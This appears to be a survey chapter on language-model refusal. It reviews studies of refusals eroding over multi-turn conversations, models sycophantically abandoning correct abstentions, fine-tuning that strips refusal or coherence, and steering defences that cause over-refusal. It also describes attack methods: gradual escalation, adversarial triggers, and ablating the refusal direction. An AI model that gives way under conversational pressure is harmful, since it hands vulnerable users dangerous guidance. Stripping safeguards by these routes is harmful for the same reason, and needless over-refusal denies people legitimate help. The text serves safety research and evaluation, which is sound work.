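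They also point out that their experiment cannot separate the effects of the number of turns, the user's accumulated messages and the model's earlier replies, because all three grow together. Models also use information unevenly across a long text and may miss parts of it, which they mention as a possible cause that has little to do with consistency. An increasingly adversarial conversation may also affect how the judge labels the later replies. Two harmful prompts are enough to show that such a decline can happen, but not how common it is across harmful requests.

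### The same three messages for every model

If a model plays the user and adapts to each reply, a decline may come from better questions as well as from weaker refusals. *TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) avoided this by fixing the user's messages in advance. Its benchmark has 500 fictional medical scenarios, each reviewed by two physicians and containing three user messages. In the first message, the user describes a serious condition, such as a dental abscess with facial swelling, says they intend to treat it without a doctor, and asks for guidance on medication. In the two follow-ups, the user pursues the same aim in a different framing, such as a general educational question, and never withdraws the stated intention.

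Eight models answered all 500 scenarios, which gave 4,000 conversations. GPT-4o labelled each reply. A reply was unsafe if it made the user's plan easier to carry out, for example by confirming a drug or giving a dose, even if it also contained a warning. Jamil and Schmitt separately counted "leaky" replies, which disclosed relevant facts about medication without recommending anything. Two physicians checked 400 of the conversations. GPT-4o matched their agreed labels on 94.3% of replies but was more lenient, finding an unsafe reply in 66.0% of these conversations, compared with 70.5% for the physicians.

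Across all eight models, 26.4% of replies were unsafe at the first turn, 63.0% at the second and 53.1% at the third. At least one reply was unsafe in 71.6% of conversations. Of the 2,915 conversations that began with a safe reply, 61.4% later produced an unsafe one, though this share varied widely between models.

| Model | First reply unsafe | At least one reply unsafe | Gave way after a safe first reply |
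|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 14.8% | 35.6% | 24.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.2% | 49.0% | 38.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 58.8% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.4% | 74.2% | 67.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 33.8% | 80.8% | 70.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55.0% | 90.6% | 79.5% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 24.8% | 86.6% | 81.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | 97.2% | 96.2% |

These results are hard to explain by concessions that build on one another. The model gave way after a safe first reply in 1,789 conversations. In 1,565 of them it did so at the very next turn, in 131 it did so after a second safe reply, and in the other 93 a leaky reply came in between. So in about 95% of cases the model had made no earlier concession to be consistent with, and consistency with its earlier replies would have favoured refusing again.

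Nor did a concession commit the model to making more. Of the 2,521 conversations with an unsafe reply at the second turn, 495 returned to a safe reply at the third. (The third message differed from the second, so the improvement may owe something to the questions themselves.)

A better explanation for these failures may be that the models gave too little weight to the earlier turns. Jamil and Schmitt consider their results consistent with this, though they didn't test the mechanism. After a safe first reply, the next reply was unsafe 75.5% of the time when the follow-up was framed as educational, but 21.5% when it was about getting the medicine from a pharmacy. The educational question looks harmless by itself, and an answer to it is relevant to the latest message. But that answer is inconsistent with the refusal the model wrote one turn earlier, and it ignores what the user has said about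 acting on the answer.

A long conversation can therefore weaken a refusal either because the model sticks too closely to an earlier concession or because it fails to take account of an earlier warning sign. These problems need different remedies, since training a model to depart from its previous replies would help with the first and might worsen the second.

Jamil and Schmitt argue that a model can be wrong to answer a follow-up question even if any pharmacology textbook answers it. In their benchmark, they judge what the information does for this particular user, who has a dangerous condition and has announced a plan to treat it alone. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) takes a similar position on requests that look ordinary but follow earlier signs of distress or harmful intent.

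The level of the figures depends on how strict the rule is and on the test conditions. Jamil and Schmitt used no system prompt (standing instructions a developer places before the conversation) and turned off extended reasoning where they could. When they reran the models under more uniform settings, several percentages changed, especially those for Grok 4.3. The rise from the first turn to the second is more reliable because every model also showed it in the rerun.

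### Scoring consistency separately

To build SafeDialBench, Cao and colleagues had human annotators write the user's messages while one of three chat models, GPT-4, Doubao or ChatGLM, replied. Every model under test receives these dialogues as its conversation history. It writes its own reply at each turn, but the history for the next turn contains the original reply instead.

A judge model gives each reply three scores from 1 to 10, for identifying the risk, handling unsafe information, and consistency, which here means holding to a safe position. Unlike a single safety score, separate scores can distinguish a model that missed the danger from one that recognised it and then gave in. That difference matters to a developer choosing what to train next.

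Each dialogue is given the lowest score from any of its turns, because one unsafe reply can undo several safe ones. Longer dialogues therefore have more chances of a low score, even if the risk at each turn stays the same. A score below 7 counts as a successful attack.

Models were usually better at responding suitably to unsafe information than at identifying it or holding a consistent position. Yi-34B-Chat, one of the strongest performers, averaged 7.87 for handling unsafe information in dialogues about aggression, but 6.93 for identifying it and 6.98 for consistency.

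Cao and colleagues show that under one family of attack, in which the user builds an argument on false premises, scores moved up and down over the first three turns and then dropped markedly after the fourth, most of all on ethics and aggression. The tested models' own concessions cannot have caused the drop, because the conversation history contained prewritten replies instead of theirs. However, those prewritten replies may have contained concessions, which a model would take as its own. The annotators also steered each dialogue towards its harmful aim, so the later messages were probably harder to handle than the earlier ones.

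These results come from an earlier generation of models. The 19 tested models include GPT-4o, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and many older and smaller ones, and the main judge was GPT-3.5 Turbo. There is no reason to expect that current models' refusals would also start to weaken after the fourth turn.

### Giving up a correct abstention

Models also abandon sound positions when nobody has asked for anything harmful. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models multiple-choice medical questions with the right answer removed, so the correct response was to abstain by choosing "none of the above". Each conversation began with a choice between abstaining and one wrong answer. At every later turn, the user proposed another wrong answer and asked whether the model would keep its choice or switch.

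Their measure is the share of n questions on which the model abstains at every turn up to turn T:

C_T = (1/n) · Σᵢ Πₜ 1(the model abstains on question i at turn t)

The function 1(…) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. One switch away from abstention therefore makes the whole product zero for that question, even if the model later abstains again.

On questions about real clinical cases from journals of the American Medical Association, GPT-5.2 kept abstaining until the end of the conversation on 49.0% of questions and GPT-4o on 19.2%. The average across all 17 models was 19.8%. Models were better at defending a correct answer. When the right answer was available and the user proposed the wrong ones one at a time, GPT-5.2 kept the right answer on 76.2% of questions and the average model on 38.9%.

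Not all of the missing abstentions were lost under pressure, because the measure includes the first turn and some models never abstained at all. (Guo and colleagues also report how far abstention fell from a single-question baseline, but the baseline column in that table repeats the figures for accuracy, so the final rates are safer to use.)

A two-turn version of the test is easier to interpret because it includes only cases in which the model abstained at first. The user then proposed either the right answer or another wrong one. On the same clinical cases, GPT-5.2 accepted 92.9% of the right answers and 20.1% of the wrong ones, while GPT-4o accepted 94.4% and 53.0%. Qwen 3 32B accepted 47.2% of each, a pattern Guo and colleagues call blind switching. They suspect that models learn in training to agree with users regardless of the suggestion's merits.

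The larger Qwen 3 models may simply have been choosing at random between "stick" and "switch". Their final abstention rates were about 6% on one set of questions and 12–13% on the other two, close to the chances of a coin landing heads four times in a row (6.25%) and three times in a row (12.5%). GPT-4o's results do not look random, since it accepted right answers far more often than wrong ones, but it still gave up about half of the abstentions it should have kept.

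Abstaining on an exam question differs from refusing a harmful request and has little to do with safety training, but abandoned abstentions resemble the failures in TAF-MED. In both, the model starts from a sound position and gives it up after a new message from the user, even though consistency favours keeping it. Part of the decline in long conversations may therefore come from a general tendency to go along with the user, which more training on harmful requests alone might not remove.

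### What a first reply predicts

Models that perform similarly on their first replies can behave very differently later. In TAF-MED, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 gave unsafe first replies at almost the same rate, 20.0% and 20.4%. When the first reply was safe, Opus later gave an unsafe one in 48.5% of conversations and GPT-5.4 in 67.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than GPT-5.4 Mini on first replies but much worse later. Jamil and Schmitt found that the ranking reversed like this in four of the 28 possible pairs of models. The first reply therefore helps predict how a model will behave later, but not well enough to replace a longer test.

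The rate of giving way can also mislead on its own. It leaves out every conversation that was unsafe from the start, which was more than half of them for Llama 4 Maverick. The remaining conversations may be the ones on which that model was most cautious. The share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply is calculated over all conversations, including those that were unsafe from the start.

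Anthropic reports an even larger contrast for conversations about suicide and self-harm. On single messages that involved clear risk, Opus 4.1 responded appropriately 97.2% of the time and Opus 4.5 98.6%. In longer conversations they scored 56% and 86%, widening the gap between them from 1.4 to 30 percentage points. The longer test also penalises models for refusing too readily and pressing resources on the user, so some of the failures were tactless rather than unsafe.

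Persistence also varies with the task. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), measures how often a model initially refuses a task but later completes it unsafely. The rate was 8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and no more than 10% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60% for Mistral Large 3. Yet Opus 4.6 gave way in nearly half of its TAF-MED conversations. The same model's failure rate can evidently vary this much with the requests and the definition of failure, so a claim that a model's refusals persist needs to specify what the user requested.

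OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew longer. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that new training had improved safe responses in long test conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It did not publish the starting rates, so it is unclear how often the model still fails.

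The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) covertly tested four public chatbots in spring 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the prompts triggered safeguards on all four, but that the safeguards did not hold. Because GAO used only one scenario per chatbot, the test shows that such failures can happen, but not how often.

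## What further fine-tuning does to refusal and coherence

Many companies fine-tune a released chat model on their own examples to teach it a task or a house style. This can weaken refusal even when the examples contain nothing harmful. It can also leave the model unable to write an ordinary reply, and a safety classifier may label its incoherent replies as harmful. A measured drop in safety can therefore come from lost refusals, lost coherence or both.

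### Harmless data and lost refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two general collections of instructions and answers. After one pass through the data, they gave each model 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 scored every reply from 1 to 5 for harm, and the harmfulness rate was the share of replies that scored 5. Training on Alpaca raised this rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama.

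The damage to refusal has two possible causes. New training may overwrite what earlier training taught, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, or practice at being helpful may make the model less likely to refuse. Larger weight updates at each step did more damage. More epochs did not necessarily do more damage, probably because an overtrained model also gets worse at writing harmful answers.

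Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that 100 harmless examples can be enough. They compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices for each chosen layer. The product of these matrices is added to the layer's weights. Their width, called the rank, limits how complex the change can be.

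The table shows each model's attack success rate (ASR), here on direct harmful requests, and its score on MMLU.

| Training on Alpaca | Llama-3.1-8B, ASR | Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B, ASR | Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% | 7.3% | 74.3% |
| Full, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| Full, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% | 57.9% | 50.6% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% | 4.5% | 74.2% |
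| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% | 9.1% | 71.7% |

Llama lost more than 13 points on MMLU after 100 examples, and after 5,000 it scored little better than the 25% expected from guessing, so few developers would keep it. Guo and colleagues nevertheless describe the loss of usefulness as mild. The LoRA result with 5,000 examples is more worrying in practice, because that Llama model still answered 44.8% of the harmful requests but kept most of its knowledge, so a developer who tested only its usefulness would notice little wrong.

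### Overridden or erased

Guo and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on harmless data overrides refusal without erasing it. They first trained a version of Llama on about 10,000 extra refusals, then measured how strongly the model's activity at each layer favoured words that begin a refusal or words that begin a compliant answer. Before the harmless fine-tuning, the refusal words were stronger in the last layers. Afterwards, they still gained strength from layer to layer, but the compliant words gained more. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that process sound, which still detected harm after fine-tuning had suppressed their refusals. Both results fit Zhao and colleagues' earlier finding that recognising harm and refusing are separate mechanisms.

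The rest of the evidence is weaker. When Guo and colleagues copied the final layer's activity from the model that refused into the one that no longer did, they recovered 96.9% of the difference between refusal and compliance. But the model only has to convert that layer's activity into token scores, so copying it carries over most of the output almost by definition. They also started the second model's replies with an apology, which cut its attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1%. They took this as a sign that its knowledge of safety had survived, but Qi, Panda and colleagues had already got a similar effect from a model with no safety training.

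Their mathematical account has a related difficulty. For each block of weights they computed a matrix

F = (1/N) · Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ

where gᵢ is the gradient of the log-probability of the desired answer to request i, meaning the direction and rate at which small changes in the weights alter it. The largest eigenvalue of F measures how sensitive the answers are in the most sensitive direction. After harmless training, this value rose 11.2 times for refusals in one part of the last layer, compared with 1.2 times for answers to science questions. Guo and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on a narrow and fragile pathway. However, the gradient of a log-probability tends to be larger when the probability is low, so some of the rise may be a consequence of the lost refusals and not their cause.

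Refusal also returns easily. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, training on ten refusals brought the attack success rate (ASR) back to zero, and 50 refusals were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples. One would expect this if fine-tuning had overridden refusal without erasing it, although a model that had lost refusal might also relearn it that quickly.

### The same training with different results

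How much refusal a model loses depends partly on chance. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on equal numbers of examples from Alpaca and Dolly. They repeated each run five times with different random seeds, which determine random choices such as the order of the examples. They tested the models on the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark, and used a classifier to count how many each model fulfilled.

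Fine-tuning raised the share of requests that models fulfilled in every case, but by varying amounts. After four epochs on Dolly, one Llama run fulfilled 73% of the requests and another 82%, though they differed only in the seed and in the random choice of tokens. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7, which makes a model pick less probable tokens more often, led the Llama models to fulfil more requests on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral models. The same model could also refuse a request on one attempt and fulfil it on the next. A small difference between two fine-tuned models, each trained and tested once, may therefore be due to chance.

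Fraser and colleagues also kept the questions from the two datasets but replaced the answers with ones generated by Llama-3.2-1B itself. Training on these did much less harm, so the process of fine-tuning cannot explain most of the damage. They attribute it to content that was new to the model. A model has little to learn from answers to which it already assigns high probability, so its weights probably also changed less.

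When researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini through the company's own service, the model became safer on average. The service's log recorded a safety evaluation, and the researchers suspect that OpenAI adds its own safeguards. The few harmful requests that the model fulfilled sometimes produced more toxic text than they had seen from the original model.

### A model that answers with one letter

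These experiments don't measure whether the fine-tuned model has become good at anything. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that researchers have often chosen training settings almost arbitrarily, whereas a developer would choose the ones that work best for the task. They therefore measured accuracy and safety together.

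They used LoRA on four small chat models: Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, and the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen 3. Each model trained separately on five harmless datasets:

- Alpaca, with general instructions
- GSM8K, with school mathematics problems
- Science10k, with science questions and worked reasoning
- ARC, with multiple-choice science questions
- BoolQ, with true-or-false questions about a passage

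They tried four adapter settings, combining a rank of 16 or 64 with training either two kinds of attention layer or all the linear layers. In total, they did 80 runs of five epochs each. After every epoch, they tested the model on 1,840 harmful prompts from four benchmarks and used the Llama Guard 3 classifier to label the replies.

Safety generally fell in the first one or two epochs and recovered later, while accuracy kept rising. By the last epoch, which a developer would be most likely to keep, both 8B models were about as safe as before training, and Qwen-4B was safer. Only Llama-1B was less safe on average. Vishnubhotla and colleagues do not know why safety recovers. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety for one of the same combinations, Llama-3.1-8B trained with LoRA on GSM8K, so the recovery may depend on the set-up.

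The Qwen models trained on ARC and BoolQ did not follow the pattern. Their harmfulness rates swung widely from epoch to epoch, and the researchers read the replies to find out why. Every correct answer in ARC is a single letter, so training makes a letter the most probable reply to an ARC question. With enough training, the model also answers every other prompt with a letter, including harmful requests. Llama Guard labelled many of these single-letter replies unsafe.

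In the most accurate version of Qwen-4B trained on ARC, accuracy on ARC rose from 78.2% to 86.9%, and the harmfulness rate measured by the classifier rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. This version had largely lost the ability to hold a conversation, so these figures alone give the false impression that it had become more capable and more dangerous. Vishnubhotla and colleagues write that the classifier mislabels a lack of capability as a lack of safety.

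They think Llama Guard fails because its training contained nothing like a harmful request followed by one letter. It may also be reacting mainly to the request, because the replies are so short. Most of these replies would be better labelled "safe", since a single letter can't contain instructions for doing harm. One-word replies need a little more care, because "true" can endorse a hateful claim put as a question. But the classifier also labelled "FALSE" unsafe when it was the whole reply to a request for help with hiding the evidence of a killing.

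The error could also make a model look safer than it is. Training on BoolQ also produced one-word replies, yet the most accurate Qwen-4B model from that training had a harmfulness rate of only 5.2%. Part of that apparent gain in safety may come from incoherent replies being labelled harmless.

### Perplexity as a warning sign

To detect such replies without reading them all, Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model. For a reply with tokens t₁ to tₙ, it is

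PPL = exp(−(1/n) · Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁))

A perplexity of 20 means that the scoring model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. The scoring model was GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Qwen-4B models whose replies had higher perplexity also tended to have higher harmfulness rates, a pattern that the misjudged letters would produce.

Perplexity is a rough measure of fluency and does not measure relevance or consistency. A smooth paragraph about rye bread would score well as a reply to any question. Repetitive text can also score well because each repetition is easy to predict, and the score for a one-letter reply is averaged over only about one token. Vishnubhotla and colleagues acknowledge that perplexity is a limited measure of coherence, and recommend either reporting it beside every safety score or rewriting the safety questions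 in the format the model was trained on. Perplexity can help identify models that need a closer look, but someone still has to read the replies to judge whether they are coherent.

### Two judges and four benchmarks

The conclusions also changed with the judge, even where the replies were ordinary text. For the models trained on Alpaca, Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared Llama Guard, which labels harm, with the SORRY-Bench classifier, which labels compliance. Compliance rates were generally higher than harmfulness rates, because a model can respond to a harmful request with safe information instead of a refusal. The two measures agreed more closely for the larger models. For Llama-1B, harmfulness fell between the first and last epochs, while compliance rose overall.

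Changing the benchmark had a similar effect. After training on GSM8K, Llama-8B's harmfulness rate was well below its original level on SORRY-Bench, but above it on 500 prompts with clearly harmful intent that the researchers had selected from the BeaverTails collection. The model, training and judge were the same in both cases. A study that used only one of these benchmarks could therefore report that learning mathematics made the model safer or less safe, depending on the benchmark.

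### SafeLoRA under a second test

SafeLoRA is a method for keeping refusal intact during fine-tuning, and Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, introduced it with striking results. It needs no extra data or training. For each layer, it subtracts the weights of the base model from those of the chat model:

V = W_chat − W_base

The difference V represents what training after pretraining changed. SafeLoRA then takes the update that LoRA learned, ΔW, and computes a version that lies along V:

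ΔW′ = (VVᵀ / ‖V‖) · ΔW

where ‖V‖ is the overall size of V. If ΔW and ΔW′ point in sufficiently different directions, the method replaces ΔW with ΔW′. Otherwise it leaves the layer alone.

In the original tests, Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on Alpaca had an ASR of 86.7% with ordinary LoRA and 6.7% with SafeLoRA. The SafeLoRA version also scored better on a test of conversation. However, the ASR counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and GPT-4 gave the ordinary LoRA replies an average harm score of 2.25 out of 5, so many of the "successes" were probably not very harmful. Hsu and colleagues left out Llama 3 because, at a sensible learning rate, fine-tuning on Alpaca raised its ASR by only about three percentage points.

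Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that the benefit depended on the model and the task. The table compares the most accurate version that each method produced and gives each version's harmfulness rate, as measured by Llama Guard.

| Model and task | LoRA, accuracy | LoRA, harmful | SafeLoRA, accuracy | SafeLoRA, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, GSM8K | 68.5% | 6.9% | 67.8% | 3.2% |
| Llama-1B, Science10k | 55.4% | 10.8% | 47.4% | 8.3% |
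| Llama-8B, Science10k | 74.1% | 3.6% | 69.9% | 6.7% |
| Qwen-4B, GSM8K | 72.8% | 8.5% | 79.1% | 6.9% |
| Qwen-8B, Science10k | 77.7% | 5.7% | 75.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen-4B, ARC | 86.9% | 48.7% | 85.9% | 5.8% |

On GSM8K, SafeLoRA made Llama-8B safer with almost no loss of accuracy, but on Science10k it made the model less accurate and less safe. Qwen-4B became both safer and more accurate on GSM8K. Choosing the safest version instead of the most accurate one gave lower harmfulness rates but could greatly reduce accuracy, and Llama-8B's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 49.7%. Those lower rates also somewhat understate harmfulness, because the researchers picked the safest version using the same score that they then reported.

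The large improvement on ARC needs a different interpretation. Vishnubhotla and colleagues observed that SafeLoRA reduced the incoherence caused by fine-tuning on ARC and BoolQ, at least in the Llama models. This makes sense because V contains everything that separates a chat model from its base model, including the tendency to answer in sentences. If SafeLoRA did the same for Qwen-4B, part of the fall from 48.7% to 5.8% came from replies becoming coherent enough for the classifier to label correctly.

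### Coherence after training on code

Much larger models can also carry the format of their training into unrelated conversations. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, studied models fine-tuned on insecure code. Earlier research had shown that such training can make a model behave badly on topics unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. As a control, they trained the same models on secure code. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and GPT-4o scored the coherence of the replies from 0 to 100.

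| Model | Before training | Secure code | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 99.2 | 95.5 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 98.4 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 98.8 | 45.6 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 96.7 | 76.7 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.0 | 28.1 | 7.4 |

Qwen3 lost 5.6 points more coherence from the harmless control than from the insecure code. Each score has a standard error of almost 3 points, so it is safer to conclude that the two did similar damage. Either way, the loss did not require harmful content. A researcher who had tested only the insecure code would probably have attributed the whole loss to the code being insecure. GPT-4o stayed coherent after both kinds of training, but this may not reflect a difference between the models, because OpenAI's service trains differently from the one used for the others.

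DeepSeek-V3.1 answered most of the questions with code after either kind of training, much as Qwen-4B had answered with letters. GPT-4o rated how well-behaved each reply was, but it could give this alignment score to only 18 of the 240 replies from the insecure version. Costa and Vicente reasonably excluded DeepSeek-V3.1 from their main analysis. Qwen3.5, which they kept, has the same problem, since its alignment score after insecure training is based on 140 of 240 replies. The replies that a judge cannot score are unlikely to be a random sample.

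A knowledge test would not have detected this loss of coherence. On 228 MMLU questions, none of the four models in the main analysis showed a detectable loss of accuracy after insecure training, and every fine-tuned version answered every question with a valid letter. MMLU asks for short answers, which models can still give when their longer writing breaks down. The eight questions were not harmful requests, so the scores on them measure coherence and do not measure refusal.

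### Refusing plain requests but not disguised ones

Most of the safety tests above used direct requests, which can make a fine-tuned model look more robust than it is. In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) compared two ways of teaching a model to refuse: preference training (also called preference optimisation) and fine-tuning on example replies alone. The models date from 2023 and 2024.

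On direct requests, several of the fine-tuned models were almost as safe as the preference-optimised ones. The researchers then used automated search to find adversarial triggers, strings of tokens that make a model more likely to comply when added to a request. After 100 steps of the search, the triggers raised the ASR by at least 40 percentage points over its level without a trigger for nearly all the fine-tuned models they followed. The rise was zero for Llama-2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β, both preference-optimised. Triggers that worked on a fine-tuned model also tended to work for requests that the search had never used.

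Meade and colleagues trained a model on replies written by Llama-2-7B-Chat. The model learned to refuse direct requests, and across five benchmarks it gave fewer harmful replies on average than Starling-7B-β. But it did not become as robust as Llama-2-7B-Chat, so learning what a refusal looks like and when a direct request calls for one was evidently not enough to acquire that robustness.

It is less certain whether preference optimisation itself makes the difference. In the one controlled comparison, Meade and colleagues trained the same 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same data by both methods, and the search broke both versions about equally fast. They suspect that the model was too small or the data too limited for preference optimisation to work well. But people had also tested several of the robust models extensively by trying to break them, which may explain some of those models'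 advantage.

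## Defences that strengthen refusal and what they cost

If ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusal, a developer may want to strengthen it again or make it more resistant to jailbreak prompts from the start. Researchers have tried changing a model's activations while it writes, changing its weights through more training, and changing the text it reads. Most of these defences reduce the attack success rate (ASR) on at least some models. Many also make models refuse more harmless requests or answer ordinary questions less accurately, and the size of these side effects varies enormously between methods.

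### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that a single direction in the space of a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses a harmful request. The usual way to find such a direction is to compare the model's activity on harmful and harmless prompts. For n pairs of prompts,

r = (1/n) · Σᵢ [h(harmfulᵢ) − h(harmlessᵢ)]

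where h is the activation at the prompt's last token in a chosen layer. Steering then adds a multiple of this direction while the model writes:

h′ = h + αr

A positive α makes refusal more likely, and removing the part of h that lies along r makes the model answer harmful requests it would have refused. (A chat model both recognises the harmful prompts as harmful and refuses them, so r may mix the two signals that Zhao and colleagues later separated.)

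A small α may change very little, because a compliant opening is still the most probable one. As α grows, the model refuses more prompts, including harmless ones. A very large α overwhelms the rest of the activation, which carries the topic, grammar and conversational context, and the text becomes incoherent.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, allowed for this in the way they scored steering towards refusal:

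S = (1/n) · Σᵢ M(yᵢ) · Q(yᵢ)

M is 1 if reply yᵢ is a refusal and 0 otherwise, and Q is 1 if the reply is coherent and 0 otherwise, so a garbled refusal gets no credit. The judge sets Q to 0 for severe repetition, unreadable text or a reply with no relevant content. Q therefore measures fluency and relevance but not consistency with earlier turns.

By this score, one direction worked about as well as two, three or five for refusals that come from safety training in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. But when the models were instructed to refuse every request, even five directions did not reliably control their refusals, and removing three or more damaged Qwen's text. The tests used 50 queries per setting and two fairly small models, but they suggest that a model has more than one way of refusing and that r captures only one of them.

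### Constant steering

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak et al., 2024) measures the effects of applying steering to every prompt. The main model was Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model from 2024, so the exact figures are out of date, but few studies report the drawbacks of steering so fully.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from the list. Each position in the list is called a feature, and some features correspond to a recognisable topic or behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues looked at which features were active while Phi-3 Mini refused one harmful request. They tried 52 of them on a sample of prompts and chose the one that raised refusals most. They then held that feature at a fixed value c. If zᵢ is the feature's ordinary value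 and dᵢ the direction it adds to the activation, the result is

h′ = h + (c − zᵢ) · dᵢ

which is the steering formula again, with α = c − zᵢ. The push is therefore strongest where the feature was inactive, which presumably includes most harmless prompts.

The refusal figures in the table come from WildGuard, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that includes jailbreaks.

| Phi-3 Mini | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K (mathematics) |
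|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Safety instruction in the system prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Feature held at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature held at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |
| Feature held at 12, only for prompts classed as unsafe | 85.9% | 9.1% | 66.2% | 84.7% |

At the higher setting, the refusal rate rose by 38 percentage points for unsafe prompts and 62 for safe ones. Few developers would accept that trade-off, especially since accuracy also fell.

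O'Brien and colleagues found that the steered model refused none of the knowledge and mathematics questions, so over-refusal does not explain its lost accuracy. It gave more wrong answers in every broad subject area, and on MMLU it answered C far more often than any other letter. Passing activations through the autoencoder without steering lowered the MMLU score by only 2.3 points, so most of the damage came from the steering.

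To test whether refusal was the cause, they repeated the experiment with a feature linked to Western philosophy. On some tests, accuracy fell at least as much as before. Asked for an email address for the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles, the model credited their creation to "the artist and philosopher Alan Turing", and when asked about cancelling a mobile phone contract, it brought up Kant. The replies were readable but off topic. They also suggest that much of the harm comes from this kind of steering, whatever behaviour it promotes. Deng and colleagues saw something similar when they steered with randomly chosen attention heads.

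Steering also seemed to help in longer conversations. Under a gradual-escalation attack of up to ten turns, holding the feature at 12 cut the average ASR from 55.9% to 32.6%. The safety instruction did slightly better, at 29.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy. However, another run with what appears to be the same instruction gave an ASR of 71.2%. O'Brien and colleagues took this discrepancy as a sign of problems with using a language model as the judge. The difference between the two runs is too large for the multi-turn figures to show which defence is better.

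### How strength changes the cost

O'Brien and colleagues also steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over a wide range of strengths, which shows the costs arriving at different points.

| Feature held at | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 59.8% | 3.1% | 68.0% | 78.9% |
| 1 | 66.3% | 4.8% | 67.1% | 80.7% |
| 2 | 73.1% | 7.2% | 64.8% | 71.7% |
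| 3 | 81.0% | 12.7% | 57.6% | 6.8% |
| 4 | 88.3% | 31.0% | 27.8% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 91.4% | 56.7% | 3.7% | 0.9% |

Refusal of unsafe prompts rises fairly steadily down the table, while the mathematics score collapses between settings 2 and 3. Mathematics may fail before multiple choice because a worked solution runs over many tokens and one bad step can spoil it. At setting 6, the MMLU score is far below the 25% that guessing would give, so the model had mostly stopped producing a usable letter. This setting also has the highest refusal rate on unsafe prompts, so it would look best to anyone who measured only that.

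Steering at low strengths can reduce jailbreaks with little loss of capability. O'Brien and colleagues held two refusal features at 4 in Phi-3 Mini and tested the model against prompts from an automated-search attack. ASR fell from 53.8% to 13.0%, while MMLU accuracy fell by three points and GSM8K accuracy rose slightly. However, the attack had optimised its prompts against the unsteered model, so they were not designed to overcome the steering. A different automated attack, which kept rewriting its prompts in response to the steered model, still succeeded 86.9% of the time with one feature held at 4. Raising the value to 12 reduced the success rate to 10.0%, but it also cut the model's MMLU accuracy by nearly half.

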